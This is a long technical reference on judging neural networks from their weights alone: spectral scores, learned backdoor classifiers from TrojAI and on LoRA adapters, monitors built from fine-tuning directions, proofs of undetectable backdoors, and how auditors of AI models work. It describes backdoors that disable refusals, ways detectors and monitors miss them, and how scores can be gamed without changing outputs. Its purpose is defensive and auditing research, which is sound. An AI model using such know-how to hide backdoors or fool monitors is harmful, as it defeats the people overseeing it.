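Statistics chosen by hand may leave out useful information. Schürholt and colleagues instead trained a network to summarise other networks' weights, in work presented at NeurIPS in 2021 and included as a chapter of *Hyper-Representations* (2024). The summarising network learns from the weights alone. A second predictor, which needs labelled models for training, then estimates accuracy or another property from the summary. This method predicted test accuracy, the generalization gap and training settings better than earlier methods did, including on networks from outside the training collection.

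This approach is hard to scale up. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 1.4 million times as many weights as one of Unterthiner and colleagues' networks. The order of the weights is also partly arbitrary. If a developer reorders the units in one layer and makes the matching change in the next, the network computes the same function. A layer of 16 filters has about 21 trillion possible orders, and a predictor that reads raw weights may treat each one as a different network. WeightWatcher avoids this problem because reordering the rows or columns of a matrix doesn't change its singular values.

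According to *The Reference Matters* (2026), methods that work directly on the parameters still scale poorly to large models, even when their design accounts for reordering. Probing methods scale better. They pass learned test vectors through the weights and use the responses to describe the model. ProbeX (2025) does this with a single hidden layer and only within a "model tree", a group of models descended from the same base. These restrictions make large models manageable, but the method doesn't help an auditor compare models from unrelated families. ProbeX is also a borderline weight-only method, since it multiplies a stored matrix by artificial vectors but never runs the whole model on real input.

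*Weight Oracles* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to read the weight matrices of a small transformer directly and predict its output on a given input. The Qwen model reached up to 99% accuracy on held-out cases, according to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026). But it could not learn to combine several multiplications and nonlinear steps in one pass, so the full method leaves some operations to ordinary code. So far this mainly demonstrates that a language model can extract information from weights, since running the small transformer is an easier way to get its output.

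### Training a classifier to find backdoors

The largest tests of backdoor detectors come from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. In a typical round, the organisers trained many models, put backdoors in some, and gave competing teams a labelled sample. The teams built detectors, which the organisers tested on models the teams had not seen.

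Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* that a simple method worked well in most competition rounds. The method trains a separate classifier for each architecture. If the models come from a common base, it first subtracts the base's weights. It then puts each block of weights on the same scale, picks the 25 blocks that best separate clean models from backdoored ones, and selects the 1,000 most informative weights from those blocks. Finally, it fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each selected weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

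Huster and colleagues tried a simpler test on a set of ResNets. A backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger, so they checked whether its weights were larger. The average Frobenius norm could not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones at all, but a classifier given the norm of each block separately was right 64% of the time. The norms therefore contained some information about the backdoors that the average did not show.

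Another TrojAI team, which included WeightWatcher co-author Michael Mahoney, trained classifiers on summary statistics such as norms, stable rank and eigenvalues. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher score than a clean one (0.5 for random guessing).

| Round | Task | Individual weights (Huster and colleagues) | Summary statistics (Reese and colleagues) |
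|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | – |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | – |
| 12 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 17 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware detection | – | 0.72 |

Most of these results are far better than any from WeightWatcher's scores on privacy leakage. They also show that backdoors often leave traces in the weights.

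A common base makes the task easier, because a weight in a given position tends to have the same role in every model. Networks that start from random weights don't share an order, and the basic method often failed on them. On vision transformers from a separate 2022 competition, its AUC was 0.44. Sorting the weights in each block by size, which removes the effect of order, raised this to 0.90. But sorting also discards information about position, and it lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81 for the vision transformers in round 11, which did share a base. An auditor therefore needs to know something about a model's origins to decide whether to sort its weights.

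### Unfamiliar backdoors and larger models

The hidden models differed more from the labelled ones in round 13 than in any other round, both in their triggers and in their general characteristics. Huster and colleagues' classifier did no better than guessing. Only one team got an AUC above 0.8, and it used trigger inversion, which requires running the model to search for an input that activates the backdoor.

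A new trigger alone may not be enough to cause such a failure. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on Fashion MNIST with two kinds of trigger, a checkerboard and a watermark. Classifiers trained on only one kind still detected the other, with AUCs from 0.83 to 1.00 when they used sorted weights. But the networks were otherwise very similar, and an auditor can't count on that similarity.

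The classifiers can also be confidently wrong. TrojAI scored their probabilities using cross-entropy, where lower is better and giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores 0.69. Huster and colleagues' classifier scored 1.14 in round 13, and the one using summary statistics scored 0.97 in round 18. In those rounds, an auditor would have done better to assume 50% for every model than to trust the classifier's probabilities.

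Reese and colleagues found similar problems across detectors, including those that run the model. Detectors built for one image round often did poorly on models from another. They also tested detectors on backdoors that work less reliably than those in the competition. For question-answering models, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. For language models, some detectors that had scored perfectly in the competition did about as well as guessing, although this test had only 12 backdoored models.

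Reese and colleagues found that their weight-based detection also got worse as models got larger, with the dataset and trigger held fixed. They suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes, while a small one needs larger changes that are easier to see. A larger model gives the classifier more features to choose from, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid picking up coincidences. Trigger inversion was arguably TrojAI's most successful approach as models grew, but the programme didn't cover models above about 7 billion parameters. Researchers have proved that some kinds of backdoor can escape any efficient detector.

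### The cost of labelled models

Huster and colleagues estimate that their method generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same architecture. An earlier language round had only about 23 labelled models for each combination of architecture and task, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Adding the round's test models to the training set roughly quadrupled the number of models per combination and brought the average AUC to 0.77.

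WeightWatcher doesn't need such a collection, so a user can apply it to a new architecture as soon as it is released. Someone training a detector for that architecture must first produce dozens of clean and backdoored versions and guess which kinds of backdoor an attacker might use. For a large language model, producing these versions could cost far more than testing the model directly.

Detectors for LoRA adapters take less compute to build. People who fine-tune a model with LoRA often publish only the adapter, a small file that contains just what fine-tuning added to the weights. Researchers can make hundreds of adapters for one base model.

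Detectors for backdoored adapters have been very accurate. *PEFTGuard* (2024) reports accuracies from 98% to 100% on adapters for Llama-2-7B with several kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) used only 20 numbers per adapter, five spectral statistics for each of the four types of attention matrix. A logistic regression on these numbers correctly classified every test adapter for three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters from Meta, Alibaba and Google. The test adapters covered tasks from answering questions to writing code.

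Perfect scores like these may partly reflect how the researchers made the adapters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple measures of an adapter's size perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters within one group, all for the same Qwen model. But longer training or a higher learning rate can also make an adapter larger. A public repository contains adapters from thousands of people who used different settings, so a size threshold based on one laboratory's collection could produce many false alarms there.

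### Language models of code

Some researchers have looked for a signature that would identify a backdoor without a labelled collection of models. In an image classifier, the final layer has a row of weights for each category. If a trigger sends every image to one category, that category's row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows. A TrojAI team found that this row often contained unusually large positive weights, which a standard outlier test could detect.

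In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) looked for the same pattern in nine models that classify code, including versions of CodeBERT and CodeT5. Some of the backdoors made a model label vulnerable code as safe when the code contained a trigger such as a useless extra line. Others, which worked at least 97% of the time, made a model treat two different pieces of code as equivalent. The weights for the attacker's chosen category showed no shift in any of the models. Hussain and colleagues then froze everything except the final layer during fine-tuning, so that the backdoor had to be in that layer, and still found no clear shift.

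They suggest that the code models are larger than the image models and that their triggers are subtler, so learning the backdoor takes only small changes. The method may also suit these tasks poorly because each has only two categories, leaving one other row for comparison. The literature review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes a second study by Hussain and colleagues, which found no significant differences between the attention weights and biases of clean and poisoned CodeBERT models.

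These results are compatible with the AUC of 0.97 on TrojAI's question-answering models. Hussain and colleagues tested one fixed signature and compared models directly, whereas a trained classifier can learn small differences that recur across dozens of example models. But someone who has downloaded a single code model usually doesn't have those examples, so the negative results better reflect their situation.

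### Comparing a model with its base

Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, as Martin did for Qwen2.5, can reveal changes that are hard to see in the full weights. Suppose the base is the matrix from the start of this reference, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and fine-tuning changes the rows to (2.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 2.1). The singular values go from 3 and 1 to 3 and 1.2, so the layer's spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, doesn't change. But the difference between the matrices has rows (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) and acts only on the direction (1, −1), so subtraction isolates the change even though that direction is the weaker one in both matrices.

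Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, examine individual directions of this difference in language models. In each layer, they take the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix, subtract the base model's version, and keep the 20 strongest directions of each difference. They argue that these directions correspond to behaviours the model acquired during fine-tuning. This step uses only the weights, with no data or labelled models. However, each direction is only a list of numbers, and finding out what it does requires running the model.

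Two methods from November 2026 try to get further without doing so. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reads a one-page summary of the weight change and decides whether it looks suspicious. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and none of 80 clean ones, but it missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Given a comparison of the models' outputs instead, which requires running the models, it caught 41 of the 48. A summary can miss a backdoor because it describes the wrong matrices. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so one of the page's main tables, which covered the feed-forward layers, was empty.

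*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses a fixed statistic to pick the most suspicious token (a word or piece of a word) from a model's entire vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two small language models, that token was part of the real trigger. This gives an auditor something specific to test, which a classifier's probability does not. But an attacker who understood the method could defeat it completely without weakening the backdoor.

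Zhong and Raghunathan's next step requires running the model. They calibrate on ordinary conversations, recording how strongly the model's internal values line up with each direction, then flag any conversation that falls outside the normal range. They tested nine combinations of fine-tuning method and trigger, using backdoors that switch off a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. In eight, this method flagged at least 93% of conversations containing the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of conversations containing the trigger, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration conversations and so looked normal.

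This monitor can catch a backdoor when somebody uses it, but an auditor usually wants to find it before then. For that purpose, Zhong and Raghunathan ran three popular models on a million conversations and had another language model summarise the conversations that matched each direction most and least strongly. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama 3.1. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of directions correctly identified Qwen as the model that used emoji most, but it was not a reliable measure of the behaviour, since OLMo had fewer emoji directions than Llama and used emoji more often.

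The number of directions also doesn't show what was in the fine-tuning data. Zhong and Raghunathan found no directions about politics in OLMo, although political content made up 2–4% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled. They suggest that these examples may not have changed the model's behaviour much. This search can find only behaviour that occurs somewhere in the conversations, which is a more serious limitation for an auditor. If none of the conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the search will miss the backdoor.

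The auditor also has to know which base model the developer used, and developers don't always disclose it, as with Cursor's Composer 2. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor on directions from the complete weights, without subtracting a base model's weights. It detected every use of the backdoor in some models and did little better than guessing in others.

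## What can weights alone not show, whatever the method?

Some of the failures described so far come from reducing each weight matrix to its spectrum. A method that uses the whole matrix, as some backdoor classifiers do, can recover part of what the spectrum leaves out. Other limits apply to every weight-only method, mainly because the weight file doesn't contain the task the model will face and because the developer may have aimed for a good score.

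### Different behaviour, same spectrum

Suppose a network sorts images into ten categories with 95% accuracy. Its final layer has ten rows of weights, one per category, and the network picks the category whose row gives the highest score. If we move every row and its bias down one place, and put the last row at the top, the network gives each image the label after the one it used to give. It is now wrong on every image it used to get right, so its accuracy is at most 5%.

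Each entry of W-transpose times W is the sum of the products of matching entries in two columns of W, so the order of the rows doesn't affect it. The spectrum is therefore unchanged, and so are alpha, weighted alpha, the norms, stable rank and the last-layer free energy. Statistics that ignore position within a layer don't change either. These include the 56 layer statistics that predicted the accuracy of small convolutional networks well. A predictor that used them would give the shifted network the same rating as the original.

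A weight matrix's singular vectors specify which input directions the matrix stretches and which output directions it maps them to. GPT's matrices, for example, have only one singular value for every 2,304 entries, and the singular vectors account for the rest. The vectors determine which features of an input a layer responds to and what it passes on, so they hold most of what the network has learned.

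Using the whole matrix helps only partly in this example, because an auditor also has to know what each output stands for. The shifted network would be 95% accurate again if someone shifted the list of category names too. Spectra fail more clearly when someone shuffles the rows of a hidden layer without making the matching change in the next layer. This usually ruins the network under any list of names but leaves every spectrum unchanged. A method that compared neighbouring layers could in principle detect the mismatch.

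In his work on spectral training methods, Martin acknowledges that rotating a layer's input directions preserves its spectrum but generally changes the network's outputs, unless the neighbouring layers change to match. He therefore proposes treating a rotation as harmless only after checking the outputs on a small batch of data, which requires running the model.

### Same behaviour, different spectrum

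A spectrum can also change without changing what the network does. Take a network that multiplies its input by a matrix, applies ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Let both matrices be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged.

Suppose we now multiply the first layer by a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1, and undo this in the second layer with entries 0.1 and 10. The first layer turns the input (3, 2) into (30, 0.2), and the second layer turns it back into (3, 2). The first layer's scores are now very different, but the outputs are the same for every input, because multiplying a number by a positive constant has the same effect before ReLU as after it.

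| First layer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 1 and 1 | 100 and 0.01 |
| Log spectral norm | 0 | 2 |
| Log Frobenius norm | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 1.00 |

The second layer ends up with the same two eigenvalues, which raises the last-layer free energy from about 1.4 to 3.4, a much worse score for the network.

Multiplying all of one layer's weights by a constant and dividing all of another's by the same constant has less effect. Alpha stays the same, and so does the average log norm, because the increase in one layer cancels the decrease in the other. Weighted alpha changes if the layers have different alphas. Suppose the alphas are 2 and 4. Multiplying the weights of the layer with an alpha of 2 by ten adds 2 × 2 = 4 to its score, and dividing the other layer's weights by ten subtracts 4 × 2 = 8. The average over the two layers falls by 2, which looks like an improvement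 even though the network computes the same function.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the parameter changes that leave a network's outputs the same. The table lists some of them and their effect on the spectra of individual matrices.

| Component | Change that preserves the outputs | Effect on spectra |
|---|---|---|
| Units that share one activation function | Reorder the units in one layer and match the order in the next | None |
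| Tanh units | Reverse the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights | None |
| ReLU units | Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by it | Can change |
| Batch normalization, which puts each unit's values on a standard scale | Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number | Can change |
| Softmax, which turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities | Add the same list of numbers to every row of the last layer | Can change |

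With a softmax output, the last layer's free energy can change while the model's probabilities stay the same. If the last layer is the 2-by-2 identity, adding 3 to every weight gives the rows (4, 3) and (3, 4). For any input, both final scores change by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. But the eigenvalues go from 1 and 1 to 49 and 1, and the free energy rises from 1.42 to 2.06. An analyst can remove this ambiguity by subtracting the average row from each row before computing the free energy.

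Attention layers allow even more freedom. Each attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. The only step in between takes weighted averages across words, so the head's output depends on the two matrices only through their product, as *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) explains. Multiplying the value matrix by any invertible matrix R, and the output matrix by the inverse of R, therefore does not change what the head computes.

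Unlike the constants in the ReLU example, R can mix directions. Suppose the value and output matrices are both the 2-by-2 identity, and R has rows (1, 5) and (0, 1). The value matrix becomes R, and the eigenvalues of RᵀR are about 27 and 0.04. The output matrix becomes the inverse of R, with rows (1, −5) and (0, 1), so their product is still the identity. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar freedom for the query and key matrices.

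These ambiguities affect scores that treat each matrix separately, but an analyst could correct for them using the weights alone. All equivalent pairs of value and output matrices have the same product, so the analyst could use the spectrum of that product. For ReLU units, the analyst could first rescale each unit's incoming weights to the same length. But WeightWatcher's thresholds for alpha come from matrices as stored, so they may not apply after these corrections.

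### How much this matters for ordinary models

People don't normally train a network and then multiply one of its units by 10 and another by 0.1. There is also some theoretical support for the idea that training tends to produce similar versions from among all the equivalent ones, which would make the ambiguity matter less.

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, study an idealised form of training in which the weights move continuously in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In a two-layer network without activation functions, one quantity that stays constant during this training is, for each hidden unit, the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights. In the identity example, this difference is 1 − 1 = 0 for both units. After the rescaling, it is 0.01 − 100 for one unit and 100 − 0.01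 for the other. Idealised training that starts with a difference of zero for both units therefore cannot reach the rescaled version.

In Nguyen and Montúfar's example with two hidden units, four independent kinds of continuous change preserve the outputs, but there are only three conserved quantities. The change without a matching conserved quantity is a rotation of the hidden units, which doesn't affect either matrix's spectrum. So in this example, ideal training restricts the changes that would alter the spectra, but not the rotation. Nguyen and Montúfar also derive the complete set of conserved quantities for the attention layers used in language models.

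This is reassuring about models from the same training recipe, but less so about models from different ones. The conserved quantities keep their initial values, so two developers who scale their initial weights differently could end up with different spectra for the same function. In practice, the quantities are not exactly constant, because training takes finite steps and algorithms such as AdamW adjust the step size for each weight separately. Such differences between recipes might have contributed to weighted alpha's poor results on torchvision's newer weights, though no experiment has tested that explanation.

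Software that prepares a trained network for use often merges each batch normalization step into the preceding weights, which multiplies each row of the weight matrix by its own number. The outputs stay the same, apart from rounding, but alpha can change. An auditor who compares a merged model with an unmerged one could mistake the effect of the merge for a difference in quality.

### The task is not in the file

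Swapping the labels on a test of cats and dogs is an artificial way to make good weights look bad, but ordinary differences between users can also affect how well a model performs. In the invented example below, two models sort images into ten categories. One user's images are spread evenly over the categories, while 80% of the other user's images belong to category 10.

| Model | Accuracy on categories 1–9 | Accuracy on category 10 | First user's accuracy | Second user's accuracy |
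|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99% | 50% | 94.1% | 59.8% |
| Y | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Model X is better for the first user and model Y for the second. A score computed only from the weights ranks the models the same way for both users, so it must be wrong for one of them. This applies to a detector that reads every weight as much as to a simple norm.

Weight-only methods can still work when information about the task comes from somewhere else. A predictor trained on thousands of networks of known accuracy learns which weights go with high accuracy on the test used to measure it. Comparing models within a family, as in the tests of ResNets on ImageNet, also fixes the task, because everyone measures accuracy on the same kind of photographs. Auditors whose own data differ from the standard test set have to judge how well a ranking on that test set carries over to their data, which they can't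 determine from the weights.

An auditor also cannot tell from the weights alone whether a behaviour is a fault, because that depends on what the model is for. A model that refuses every question about medicines might suit a children's homework service but be useless to a pharmacist. Even with a perfect description of the model's behaviour, the auditor would not know which use the buyer has in mind.

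### What theory rules out

Even with a fixed task, any formula is limited in how well it can estimate a model's error. Many theorists have proposed generalization bounds, which are upper limits on a model's error on new data. A typical bound adds a penalty for complexity to the error on the training data.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no such bound can be close to the true error for every training algorithm and every kind of data when the models are flexible enough relative to the amount of training data. This holds even for bounds computed from both the trained model and its training data, so it also holds for bounds computed from the weights alone.

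For example, suppose a network is flexible enough to learn any labelling of 1,000 images with two possible labels. A developer trains it on 500 of the images, and it fits them perfectly. If its labels for the other 500 also happen to be correct, its error over the whole collection is zero. If the correct labels for those 500 are unrelated to the network's guesses, it gets about 250 of them wrong, for an overall error of about 25%.

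The network and its training data are the same in both cases, so any formula gives the same estimate. An estimate of 12.5% is off by 12.5 percentage points either way, and any other estimate is further off in one of the cases. Gastpar and colleagues prove more generally that no formula can guarantee an estimate that is off by less than about 12.5 percentage points if the training set is no larger than half the number of examples that the models could label in every possible way. They also show that such failures are common across combinations of algorithms and data.

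Knowing the training algorithm helps but doesn't remove the problem. An algorithm that learns some tasks well favours certain patterns. If the training examples from a different task fit one of those patterns, the algorithm may produce the same model, which will do badly on new examples from that task. In one of Gastpar and colleagues' cases, a task in modular arithmetic with 11 possible answers, a trained model is either right every time or wrong ten times out of 11. No formula can estimate its error to within 0.45 more than about 60% of the time, while choosing between the two outcomes by coin toss would succeed 50% of the time.

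A score such as alpha could still work on real image or language models despite these results. Gastpar and colleagues say that a bound can be tight under suitable assumptions about the data or the training algorithm, and they recommend stating those assumptions explicitly. They accept that other researchers may interpret their theorems differently, or may not think a bound needs to be tight in every case. Martin and colleagues similarly argued that practical models are not worst cases. But an auditor can't tell from the weights alone whether a particular model meets the assumptions. The theorems concern estimates of error, so they are a more direct obstacle to judging a single model than to ranking similar ones.

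*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect some backdoors, even with full access to the weights. The proof covers two simple classes of model: those that use random Fourier features, and ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of random features. It doesn't cover the large language models that people download today, but it does mean that no practical backdoor classifier, however good its results, can be guaranteed to work on every model.

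Backdoors are harder to hide when the attacker relies on poisoned training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. To install one, the attacker must teach the model to recognise the trigger, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn to recognise it in the same way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed.

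But the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, which the weights don't supply. Kaneko's proof also addresses reconstructing the trigger condition, which is a different problem from detecting that a model has a backdoor. The proof is therefore little help to someone who has only a downloaded file and no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

### Training towards the score

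A score is most informative when the developer wasn't trying to improve it. If training pushes a model towards a particular alpha, finding that alpha in the finished weights is not independent evidence that the training went well.

Researchers have already built WeightWatcher's scores into training. In *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) added to the training loss a penalty that grows with weighted alpha or stable rank, so training reduces the score along with the network's errors. The table shows test accuracy for a small fully connected network and for ResNet18. KMNIST is a collection of handwritten Japanese characters.

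| Penalty | Small network, KMNIST | Small network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.19% | 54.97% | 92.65% |
| Weight decay | 89.44% | 55.56% | 93.15% |
| Weighted alpha | 89.60% | 55.72% | 93.04% |
| Stable rank | 89.48% | 55.82% | 93.19% |

Both spectral penalties improved accuracy over no penalty. Their results differed from those of ordinary weight decay by at most 0.26 percentage points, though, and for ResNet18 the weighted alpha penalty did slightly worse. An auditor comparing a network trained with the weighted alpha penalty to one trained with weight decay could see a clear difference in weighted alpha and wrongly expect a clear difference in accuracy.

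Xiao and colleagues also warn against applying the penalty throughout training, because it can over-regularize the network. One of their variants fades out as training proceeds, and another switches off when the total weighted alpha falls below a chosen threshold. Models trained with the same threshold could end up with similar scores even if their accuracies differed, and weighted alpha would then be of little use for ranking them.

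Martin's WW-PGD, the correction to AdamW mentioned earlier, acts on the spectrum more directly. After each pass through the training data, it takes a layer's largest eigenvalues and moves them part of the way towards a pattern in which the second is half the first, the third is a third of the first, and so on. A power law with an alpha of 2 produces this pattern. The method scales this target so that the product of the eigenvalues stays the same. For example, it would move eigenvalues of 4, 3 and 2 towards 5.24, 2.62 and 1.75. It then rebuilds the matrix with the original singular vectors and mixes the result with the matrix AdamW produced.

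The correction therefore changes the numbers that determine alpha while keeping the directions that hold most of what the layer has learned. In Martin's MNIST test, it moved the first layer out of the range that WeightWatcher flags as overfitted, but accuracy didn't improve.

Even if WW-PGD turned out to help other models, such as badly overfitted ones, an alpha near 2 would mainly show that the developer had used WW-PGD. Showing that the model had improved would require other evidence, such as a test on new data.

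A developer can improve a model's score without retraining it. In a ReLU network, moving scale from a layer with a high alpha to one with a low alpha lowers weighted alpha as far as the developer likes. Rescaling whole layers doesn't change alpha itself, but rescaling individual units or applying an invertible matrix inside an attention head can. All of this can be done without changing the model's outputs beyond rounding error, so running the model on test data would not reveal it.

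## How can an outside auditor use weight-only results?

A developer can improve a model's spectral scores without changing its outputs, so an auditor can't base a conclusion on the scores alone. The scores can still help the auditor decide what to test. How much they help depends on what else the auditor can see and whether running the model is practical.

### What auditors examine

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model may miss serious faults. Auditors can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have the weights, the freedom to train the model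 further, and "outside-the-box" information such as the code, the training data and the developer's own test results.

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model already has the weights but mostly lacks the outside-the-box information. However, the argument for giving auditors the weights doesn't support weight-only diagnostics. The techniques that Casper and colleagues list for auditors with full access include fine-tuning a model to bring out dormant abilities and using its internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. Both require running the model. The list doesn't include statistics of the stored weights.

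*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, because a model's outputs are concrete evidence of how that system behaves. By that standard, an auditor who downloads a model but only computes the spectra of its weights has done less than the minimum.

Reviews of closed models draw on a much wider range of evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the risks from Anthropic's own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". The section makes eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its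 headings cover what the models can do covertly, experience with earlier models, the training process and the monitoring of use inside the company. The only heading that mentions weights is about keeping them secure.

The METR reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, according to the Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The internal version described past incidents and how the monitoring had responded, which led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than public information suggested. No weight-only method could have led them to that conclusion, because a spectrum contains no record of incidents.

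Other reviews used tests as well as documents. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, drawing on outside research and its own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete. For another review, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions.

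### Access and rules

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 reports that the team has six members and can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval, although the company can require it to remove certain kinds of information. Anthropic normally withholds details of its models' architecture even from this team, because it considers them likely to cause harm if leaked and rarely relevant to risk. WeightWatcher's output would reveal some of those details because it lists every layer with its dimensions. An auditor of a closed model might therefore have more trouble getting WeightWatcher's table of alphas than a list of safety incidents.

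Readers may be unable to check an audit's results even when the auditor has wide access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions freely. An advantage of spectral analysis is that anyone can download an open-weight model and repeat the calculation on the same file. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also says that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

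The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign up must have independent external evaluators test their models, unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The Commission was due to gain powers to enforce the AI Act's rules, including by demanding access to models, on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

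Whether two models count as similarly safe depends partly on their benchmark results, so matching alphas alone would not be enough. An auditor who wants to rely on spectral scores in a regulatory filing should first ask the regulator whether it would accept them.

### Recording the file and the settings

Suppose an auditor downloads a language model with 32 layers of seven weight matrices each. Its developer fine-tuned it from a known base model, and six other developers have published fine-tuned versions of the same base. The model and the numbers below are invented.

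The auditor starts by computing the weight file's hash, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes. The auditor needs the hash to show later which version they examined, because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its name. If the developer also publishes a hash, a match shows that the download is complete and unaltered. Choosing a file format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, also helps because some older formats can run hidden code when a program opens them.

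The auditor then records the version of WeightWatcher and every non-default setting, since both can change alpha. The auditor should also record the numerical precision of the weights. Many people publish compressed copies that store each weight in four bits instead of 16. The rounding barely affects the largest eigenvalues but can noticeably raise the smallest ones, which affect last-layer free energy. Some compressed files also store codes that a program must convert back into weights before computing a spectrum. An auditor should compare 16-bit files with 16-bit files where possible.

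### Choosing a comparison and finding unusual layers

The six sister models are a good comparison group because their matrices have the same shapes and started from the same weights. Models of the same design with different training recipes would be worse, since weighted alpha stopped ranking ResNets reliably when their developers changed the recipe. The auditor should choose the group, the scores and the threshold for a flag before looking at the results, because six scores for each of 224 matrices make 1,344 numbers, and some will look odd in any model.

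In this example, the downloaded model's average alpha is 3.41, and the sister models' averages are all close to 3.40. But the last feed-forward matrix in layer 14 has an alpha of 5.2, while the sisters' alphas for that matrix average 3.3. An auditor has to look at individual layers because a difference of 1.9 in one matrix out of 224 changes the model's average by less than 0.01.

| | Downloaded model | Six sister models |
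|---|---|---|
| Alpha, default fit | 5.2 | 3.1 to 3.5 |
| Eigenvalues in the tail | 60 | 380 to 430 |
| KS distance | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Alpha, fitted to the top 400 eigenvalues | 4.6 | 3.1 to 3.5 |

The program put the cut-off much further to the right in the downloaded model, leaving only 60 eigenvalues in the tail. The larger KS distance may only reflect the shorter tail. To make the comparison fairer, the auditor fits the top 400 eigenvalues in all seven models. The difference shrinks from 1.9 to 1.3, so about a third of it came from the cut-off. The remaining 1.3 is still large compared with the standard error of about 0.2.

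An alpha outside the sister models' range is not enough to justify a flag. Even if the downloaded model were no different from the others, it would have the highest or lowest of the seven alphas for two matrices in seven, or about 64 of the 224. A better test measures how far each matrix's alpha is from the average for the same matrix in the other six models, then compares the largest difference from each of the seven models. If no sister's largest difference exceeds 0.5, the downloaded model's difference of 1.3 stands out. But an ordinary model would still have the largest difference one time in seven. Reducing that false-alarm rate to 5% would take 19 sister models.

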